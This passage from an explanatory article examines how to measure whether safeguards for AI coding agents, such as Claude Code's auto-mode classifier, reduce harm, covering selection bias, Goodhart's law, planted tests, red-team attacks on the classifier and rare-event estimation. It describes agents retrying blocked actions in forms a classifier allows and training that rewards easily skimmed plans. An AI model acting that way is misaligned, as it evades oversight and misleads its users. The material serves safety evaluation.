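The alarms would have falsely indicated harm, but they would have correctly indicated exposure to it, because nothing in the setup distinguished a scratch table from one that the business depended on. On another task, the same permissions could have led to a real loss.

A count of destructive commands can also rise just because people do more cleaning up. If a company's agents drop 100 production tables in one month, 5 of them by mistake, and 200 the next month, again 5 by mistake, the count doubles while the harm stays the same. To check for this, an analyst has to find out whether anybody needed what the agents deleted. The analyst can look for an instruction from the user, compare the target with a list of what existed before the session, and ask the owner whether anything is missing.

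Automatic rules can do only part of this. By default, Claude Code's classifier lets the agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but generally blocks it from deleting a database or similar resource that it didn't create and the user didn't name. The scratch tables belonged to the developers, so a monitor with this rule might still have raised a false alarm.

Salomon and colleagues recommend recording the dangerous combination itself, including which agents have it and for how long. This is a steadier proxy for exposure because it doesn't depend on what the agents delete. Three configurations were exposed in this case, and the count would have been the same if the agents had dropped no tables. To remove the exposure, Salomon and colleagues would make production access read-only by default, with temporary extra rights and a separate authorisation for commands that change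 the database's structure.

All three work for Bluebear Security, and they keep the underlying records confidential. They don't present the case as evidence of how common such events are.

### Comparing only flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, with its harmful shares of 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, has a selection problem. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level, but the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and different flag rates could even reverse the order. The flag rate is the share of all sessions that the system flags. If the system flags every harmful session:

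Harmful share of all sessions = flag rate × harmful share of flagged sessions

The flag rates in this table are invented.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Flag rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Flagged per 100,000 sessions | 100 | 333 |
| Harmful per 100,000 sessions | 6.3 | 8.0 |

With these rates, auto mode has 27% more harmful sessions than manual approval. It has more whenever its flag rate is over about 2.6 times the rate with manual approval (6.3/2.4). If the flag rates were equal, auto mode would have 62% fewer harmful sessions, and if its flag rate were lower, it would have fewer still.

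The flag rate may be higher in auto mode because the agent can work for longer without stopping, and a session with more actions has more chances to trigger a flag. The system might also flag attempts that the classifier then blocks. This would add harmless sessions to the flagged auto mode group and lower its harmful share, even if the number of harmful sessions stayed the same.

Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing, for each mode, the total number of sessions, the number flagged and the number found harmful. Readers could also use these counts to judge whether the difference between modes might be due to chance. If each mode had 100 flagged sessions, the reported percentages would mean about 6 harmful sessions against 2, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If each had 1,000, they would mean about 63 against 24, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

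Readers would also need to know what triggers a flag and how many harmful sessions the system misses in each mode. To estimate the misses, Anthropic would have to check a sample of unflagged sessions, weighted towards those with risky commands or production access. Even complete counts would not show that auto mode caused the difference, because people mostly chose their own mode.

### When a proxy becomes a target

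Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People find ways to improve the number without improving what it was supposed to represent.

Suppose a manager wants more careful supervision and tells developers to reject at least 5% of permission prompts. Of 100,000 prompts, 100 are dangerous, and the developers catch 14 of them. They can meet the target by rejecting 4,986 harmless prompts. The approval rate falls from about 97% to 95%, but 86 dangerous actions still run. Developers could meet a target for review time just as easily by leaving prompts open for longer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the measures of attention they propose are subject to Goodhart's law. They add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

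The agent itself can also adapt to the measure. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by signals such as task completion and user disapproval. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop:

1. Tired users approve plans without reading them closely.
2. Developers treat these approvals as evidence that the plans were good.
3. Training then favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.
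4. Users find it harder to notice problems, and approve even more.

This could happen without any developer intending it. But it is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues don't report an experiment that shows the whole loop in a deployed agent.

Something similar could happen within a single session. When Cursor's or Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and can try another way. The new attempt may be safer, or it may do the same damage in a form the classifier allows. Either could produce a low rate of interruptions. To find out which is more common, people could grade a random sample of the actions agents tried after a block, without knowing whether the classifier had allowed them.

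Another check is to use tests that the developer has never seen. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened auto mode's classifier against them. Because the classifier might only have learned to recognise those attacks, Apollo tested it again on a separate set that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses.

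A company that sets targets for human review could hold back some planted tests in the same way. If review times rise but the catch rate on those tests does not, the staff are probably meeting the target without paying more attention.

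## How can a study estimate net harm without waiting for enough incidents?

When incidents are too rare to count, researchers can measure each term of the harm equation separately and multiply the results. To find the effect of a safeguard, they measure each term among users who have it and among similar users who don't. The rate ratio is then the product of four smaller ratios:

Rate ratio = ratio of actions per session × ratio of danger probabilities × ratio of uncaught shares × ratio of lasting-damage probabilities

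| Term | How to measure it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | Telemetry | Ordinary logs |
| Probability of danger | Labelled samples of actions, or rare-event estimation | Thousands of actions or simulated runs |
| Probability of going uncaught | Planted tests for people, labelled cases for a classifier | Hundreds of people or cases |
| Probability of lasting damage | Recovery drills | Dozens of drills |

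In a recovery drill, a team deletes a copy of a database and checks whether it can restore the data from its backups. If 5 of 50 drills fail, the estimated probability of lasting damage is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 21%.

### Consent and realism in planted tests

A planted test needs only about 100 people per group to detect a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%. It is harder to make the test resemble real work without mistreating the people who take it.

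Anthropic didn't tell its paid testers what it was evaluating, which is reasonable in a study people sign up for. A vendor that planted test commands in its customers' real work would need their permission, because a fake request to delete the production database could lead an engineer to stop work, revoke keys and wake up colleagues. The vendor could ask users in advance whether it may occasionally show them test prompts, and explain each test as soon as they answer. If an employer runs the tests, managers should see only group results, or staff may feel that they can't refuse. Volunteers may be more careful than other users, and comparing how often each group chooses auto-approve would give some idea of the difference.

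The planted command has to fit the task. A request to drop a database reveals the test if the project has no database. Researchers can adapt commands from real incidents. They should include some that look routine, because a test with only obvious dangers will probably overstate the catch rate.

Users who are asked for consent learn that tests exist, which may make them read prompts more carefully. Frequent tests would increase this effect because dangerous prompts would no longer be rare. Suppose a company has 2,000 developers who each answer 100 prompts a week, and it tests each of them once a quarter. One prompt in 1,300 is then a test, and the company gets 2,000 results a quarter, enough to estimate a catch rate of 13.6% to within about 1.5 percentage points. To check whether testing changes behaviour, the company could test a random group of developers monthly and the rest quarterly.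 If the monthly group catches a larger share of its tests, the tests are making people more careful, and the catch rate without any tests is probably lower than either group's.

Planted prompts also reach only people who still see prompts. Suppose half of a product's users catch 25% of dangerous commands and the other half catch 2%, for an average of 13.5%. After the product adds a safeguard, the second half switches to auto-approve and catches none. The catch rate among people who still answer prompts is now 25%, which looks like an improvement, but the rate across all users has fallen to 12.5%. Researchers should therefore calculate the rate across everyone in the group, and count auto-approved actions as uncaught unless the user interrupts them in time.

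### What 52 real cases say about a classifier

Researchers can test a classifier on recorded actions without involving users, but they need real dangerous actions to test it on. Anthropic had only 52 for its March 2026 test of auto mode, because an agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody had to notice and label it. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

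With so few cases, the interval around the classifier's 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need about 220 cases to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points. It also tested the classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them. That interval is much narrower, at 4.4% to 7.3%, but it applies only to artificial cases of one kind of danger, so it can't replace the estimate from real cases, which cover other ways an agent can exceed its instructions.

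A vendor can lower the miss rate by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first, a quick filter, missed 6.6% of the real cases and would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The second stage rechecks whatever the filter flags, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With the filter alone, some users would probably have switched the classifier off because it blocked so many ordinary actions.

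In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Risk compensation could raise the miss rate if users who trust the classifier give vaguer instructions, which may make it harder for the classifier to tell what they agreed to. A test on old recordings would not detect this change, so the vendor should keep collecting cases after it introduces the safeguard.

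### Estimating rare dangerous actions

If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 labelled actions will contain about ten dangerous ones. This is enough for only a rough estimate, because a count of ten has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 18. For rarer actions, a vendor can run the agent on the same simulated task many times. But if the agent does something dangerous in 1 run in 10,000, estimating that probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes a million runs.

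Importance sampling can reduce this number. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe the principle, which is to sample from a different distribution in which the event is common and then correct for the difference. In an invented example with a destructive command, it works like this:

1. Modify the model so that it runs the command in 20% of runs instead of 0.01%.
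2. Run the modified agent 1,000 times. About 200 runs will contain the command.
3. Give each of those 200 runs a weight, which is the probability that the original model would produce exactly that run, divided by the probability that the modified model would. If the command can occur in only one way, the weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of runs. The estimate is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

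The standard error is about 6% of the estimate. Reaching the same precision with the original agent would take 2.5 million runs. The weights are easy to calculate because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. But this requires access to these probabilities, so vendors can use the method more easily than their customers.

If the event can happen in several ways, the method can give a wrong estimate in almost every study, even though the estimates are correct on average. Suppose the original agent destroys data in 0.01% of runs, using a database command in 0.006% and a Python script in 0.004%. The modified model uses the database command in 20% of runs, but the script still only in 0.004%. In 1,000 runs, there is a 96% chance that the script never appears, which gives an estimate of about 0.006%, 40% too low. If the script appears once,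 its weight is 1 and the estimate jumps to about 0.106%, more than ten times too high.

Researchers have recently developed several ways to modify language models for this purpose. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steer a model towards harmful answers by adding a vector to its internal state. In tests on small open models, their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their results also show that testing each request once isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts.

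*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for much rarer events. It trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, ordinary sampling needed over 800 times as much computing as this method, even counting the computing used for training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value. Both results are for GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model. The events were appearances of a particular word in its output, chosen because researchers can check their probability. On a larger model, Gemma-2, the reduction in computing was generally smaller and the errors were larger.

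For more common events, training can use more computing than it saves. When the event was three words in a given order, with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, the method used more than twice as much computing as ordinary sampling. If an agent's dangerous actions are about that common, a vendor may be better off simply running the agent many times.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate how often a model fails after training has made the failure rarer. Using the versions from before and after that training, they reverse its effect and continue past the original model until the failure is common. They then measure the failure rate and extrapolate back to the trained model. In their main example, the failure is code that checks a secret in a way that can leak information through the time the check takes.

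ALE needs up to about 1,000 labelled runs, plus a larger set without labels. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. Importance sampling on the same runs sometimes missed the kinds of failure that mattered, and one of its estimates was 1.3% of the measured rate. ALE's extrapolation was 31% too high in that case, but in another it was about an eighth of the measured rate. The tests covered short pieces of code from one model, so they don't show how well ALE would work for an agent during a long session.

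Developers also have to decide whether underestimating or overestimating the risk is worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that some methods return zero for the rarest events, while others tend to estimate too high. The best method depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates. A vendor would usually rather overestimate the risk of losing a production database than underestimate it.

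### These methods hold users' behaviour fixed

Rare-event methods estimate how likely a model is to do something in a given situation. Risk compensation changes the situations people put the model in, so these methods can't detect it by themselves.

Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action in 1 in 500 sessions when it has a production key and in 1 in 10,000 when it doesn't. If 10% of sessions have the key, the overall rate is 2.9 in 10,000 sessions. If users respond to a safeguard by granting the key in 18% of sessions, the overall rate rises about 50%, to 4.4 in 10,000. Rare-event estimation would return the same two probabilities before and after the safeguard, so the vendor can detect the rise only by combining them with telemetry on how many sessions have the key.

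Small changes in wording can also greatly raise the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, and in one case the probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. They note that applying their method to conversations would require a model of how the user responds. That model would have to include risk compensation, which is what researchers would be using the method to measure.

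Methods that estimate risk across many users have to make similar assumptions. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often users trick a language model into breaking its safety rules. It splits one very small probability into a chain of larger ones, so that 1 in 100,000 becomes five steps of 1 in 10. But the share of hostile users is an input the researchers choose. If a safeguard changed that share, somebody would have to measure the change separately.

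### Multiplying the terms

Suppose a new safeguard only looks protective, and users respond by raising auto-approve from 20% to 40% of sessions. In the other sessions, they catch 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, so 86.4% go uncaught. Nobody catches any in auto-approved sessions. If dangerous actions are equally common in both kinds of session, the uncaught share is:

- Before: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.864 = 0.891
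- After: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.864 = 0.918

Uncaught danger rises by only 3%, because the reviews that users gave up were catching little. If the number of actions and the probability of lasting damage stay the same, severe harm also rises by 3%. At the session study's base rate, detecting that increase directly would take about 32 million sessions per group. Even if all users went from reviewing everything to reviewing nothing, uncaught danger would rise by 16% (1/0.864 = 1.16).

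If users also give the agent more access, and this makes dangerous actions 50% more common, as in the production key example, uncaught dangerous actions rise by about 55% (1.03 × 1.5 ≈ 1.55). A study could detect a rise that large in harm counts with about 125,000 sessions per group.

The next table starts from this 55% rise and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Rise in uncaught danger |
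|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve share afterwards (40%) | 20% or 100% | 50% or 68% |
| Users' catch rate (13.6%) | 5% or 90% | 52% or 146% |
| Increase in dangerous actions (1.5 times) | None or 2 times | 3% or 106% |

For users as inattentive as the testers, access affects uncaught danger far more than auto-approve does. If users catch 90% of dangerous actions, auto-approve matters too, and doubling it alone raises uncaught danger by 64%. Varying the testers' catch rate across its statistical interval, 12% to 16%, changes the 55% by only about a point either way. The result depends much more on whether real engineers catch dangerous actions at a rate similar to the testers'.

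Multiplying averages is again misleading if high risks occur together. In the production-key example, the 18% of sessions with the key account for about four-fifths of the dangerous actions. Suppose users catch 90% of dangerous actions when they review, and auto-approve 40% of all sessions. Almost five times as many dangerous actions go uncaught when that 40% includes every session with the key as when it includes none of them. An analyst should therefore multiply the terms separately for each kind of session and add the results.

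### A safeguard that works

Now suppose classifier review replaces all prompts and also covers the 20% of sessions that previously had no reviewer. The classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, compared with 89.1% that went uncaught before. Users again respond by granting access that makes dangerous actions 50% more common. The result depends heavily on how careful users were before.

| Users' earlier catch rate | Uncaught before | Change from the classifier alone | Change with extra access | Offset |
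|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 89.1% | 81% lower | 71% lower | 12% |
| 90% | 28% | 39% lower | 9% lower | 77% |

The same response cancels 12% of the protection for inattentive users and 77% for careful ones. If the classifier's true miss rate were 30%, the top of its interval, careful users would be slightly worse off even if they granted no extra access, because 0.30/0.28 = 1.07.

To put an interval around a product of independent estimates, statisticians usually work with logarithms, because the variances of the logarithms add up. For the inattentive users, suppose the 50% increase in dangerous actions comes from a study with a 95% interval of 20% to 90%. The variances are then roughly:

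- Classifier's miss rate, from 52 cases: 0.092
- Increase in dangerous actions: 0.014
- Uncaught share before, from 1,053 testers: 0.0001

The total variance is 0.106, which gives a standard error of 0.325. The rate ratio is 0.29, with an interval of about 0.15 to 0.55, so uncaught danger falls by 45% to 85%. The 52 cases contribute 87% of the variance, so labelling more real cases would improve this estimate far more than recruiting more testers. With 520 cases and the same miss rate, the interval would shrink to about 0.22 to 0.39.

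The interval accounts only for random variation. The estimate also depends on the assumptions that the testers resemble real users and that the classifier catches the new dangerous actions as well as the old ones. A predicted fall of 71% is large enough to check in harm counts, because detecting it would take only about 38,000 sessions per group. If a vendor with millions of sessions found no such fall, at least one of the assumptions would have to be wrong.

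### Can near misses stand in for severe harm?

A study can also measure less severe events. The session study found 1,361 episodes of easily reversed damage, or about 124 for each severe one. Detecting a 10% rise in these episodes would take about 25,000 sessions per group, compared with 3.1 million for severe ones. Such a rise would be evidence about severe harm only if the ratio between the two stays the same.

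People have argued about whether minor accidents can be used to predict serious ones since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, claimed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that Heinrich's original records are unavailable and that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel concluded that BP had wrongly treated its improving injury rates, which reflect accidents such as slips and falls, as a sign that its refineries were safe from such disasters.

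The critics' point applies to coding agents too. In the session study, damage to external systems was much more common among severe episodes than among easily reversed ones. By the published figures, about 46 episodes damaged external systems, and 5 of them were severe. If users gave agents more access and the number of such episodes doubled, the expected number of severe episodes would rise from 11 to 16 (45%), but the total number of damage episodes would rise by only 3%. Counting less severe damage to external systems separately would reveal the change.

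Near misses, in which somebody stops a dangerous action in time, are even less reliable when supervision changes. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions and users catch 17% of them, so 170 are near misses and 830 run. If the catch rate falls to 5%, near misses fall by 71% to 50, while the number of dangerous actions that run rises by 14% to 950. Analysts should count all attempts by adding near misses to uncaught actions, or estimate the total by measuring the catch rate with planted tests and dividing the number of near misses by it. Here, that gives 50/0.05 = 1,000 attempts.

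Road safety researchers have a more careful way to use near misses. They film a junction and measure how closely vehicles miss each other, for example as the time between one car leaving a spot and another reaching it. A crash corresponds to a gap of zero. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, then lets them extrapolate from the small gaps they observe to crashes they haven't seen. For near misses beyond a chosen threshold, the standard formula is:

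Probability that a near miss is a crash = (1 + *ξd*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *d* is the distance from the threshold to a crash, *σ* describes how far near misses typically go beyond the threshold, and *ξ* describes how quickly the extreme cases become rarer. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*d*/*σ*).

Suppose a junction has 200 gaps of under one second a day, so *d* is 1 second, and *σ* is 0.1 seconds. The formula predicts about 3.3 crashes a year if *ξ* is zero, one every 14 years if *ξ* is −0.05, and 22 a year if *ξ* is 0.05. Researchers need many observations to tell these values of *ξ* apart, and they should check the predictions against real crash records.

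To use this method for agents, a vendor would need a similar measure of how close an agent came to severe harm, such as the share of a database it deleted before somebody stopped it. Many severe incidents have no such measure. At PocketOS, a single command deleted everything, and there were no smaller deletions to extrapolate from. Angell and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the estimated probability that a request would produce a harmful answer. Using 30% of their reworded requests, they accurately predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a request with a probability above a given level.

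The ratio of less severe to severe events is most likely to be stable when both have the same cause and the safeguard affects both equally. People must also be as likely to notice and report each kind of event after the safeguard is introduced as they were before. For example, accidental deletions that a backup reverses are a good guide to permanent ones, as long as backup quality stays the same. Failed tests are a poor guide to leaked secrets because they have little in common.

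### What to report

A study of risk compensation should state the smallest effect it could have detected. With 100,000 sessions per group at the session study's base rate, the smallest increase in severe harm detectable with 80% power is 62%. The study should also state the upper end of its confidence interval, which is the largest increase the results don't rule out. In the earlier example with 53 incidents in each group, that was 46%.

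A study that uses a proxy should state which term of the harm equation the proxy affects and what happened to the other terms. More use of auto-approve can change the share of dangerous actions that go uncaught, but it doesn't show whether users also granted more access. The calculation should include any unmeasured term as an assumption, with a range of plausible values.

The study should also list the assumptions that connect the proxy to harm. In the classifier example, these include how careful users were before the classifier was introduced and whether the probability of lasting damage stayed the same. It helps to state how wrong an assumption would have to be to reverse the conclusion. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous actions before the classifier, such actions would have to become 5.2 times as common to cancel its benefit. If users caught 90%, they would only have to become about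 1.6 times as common.
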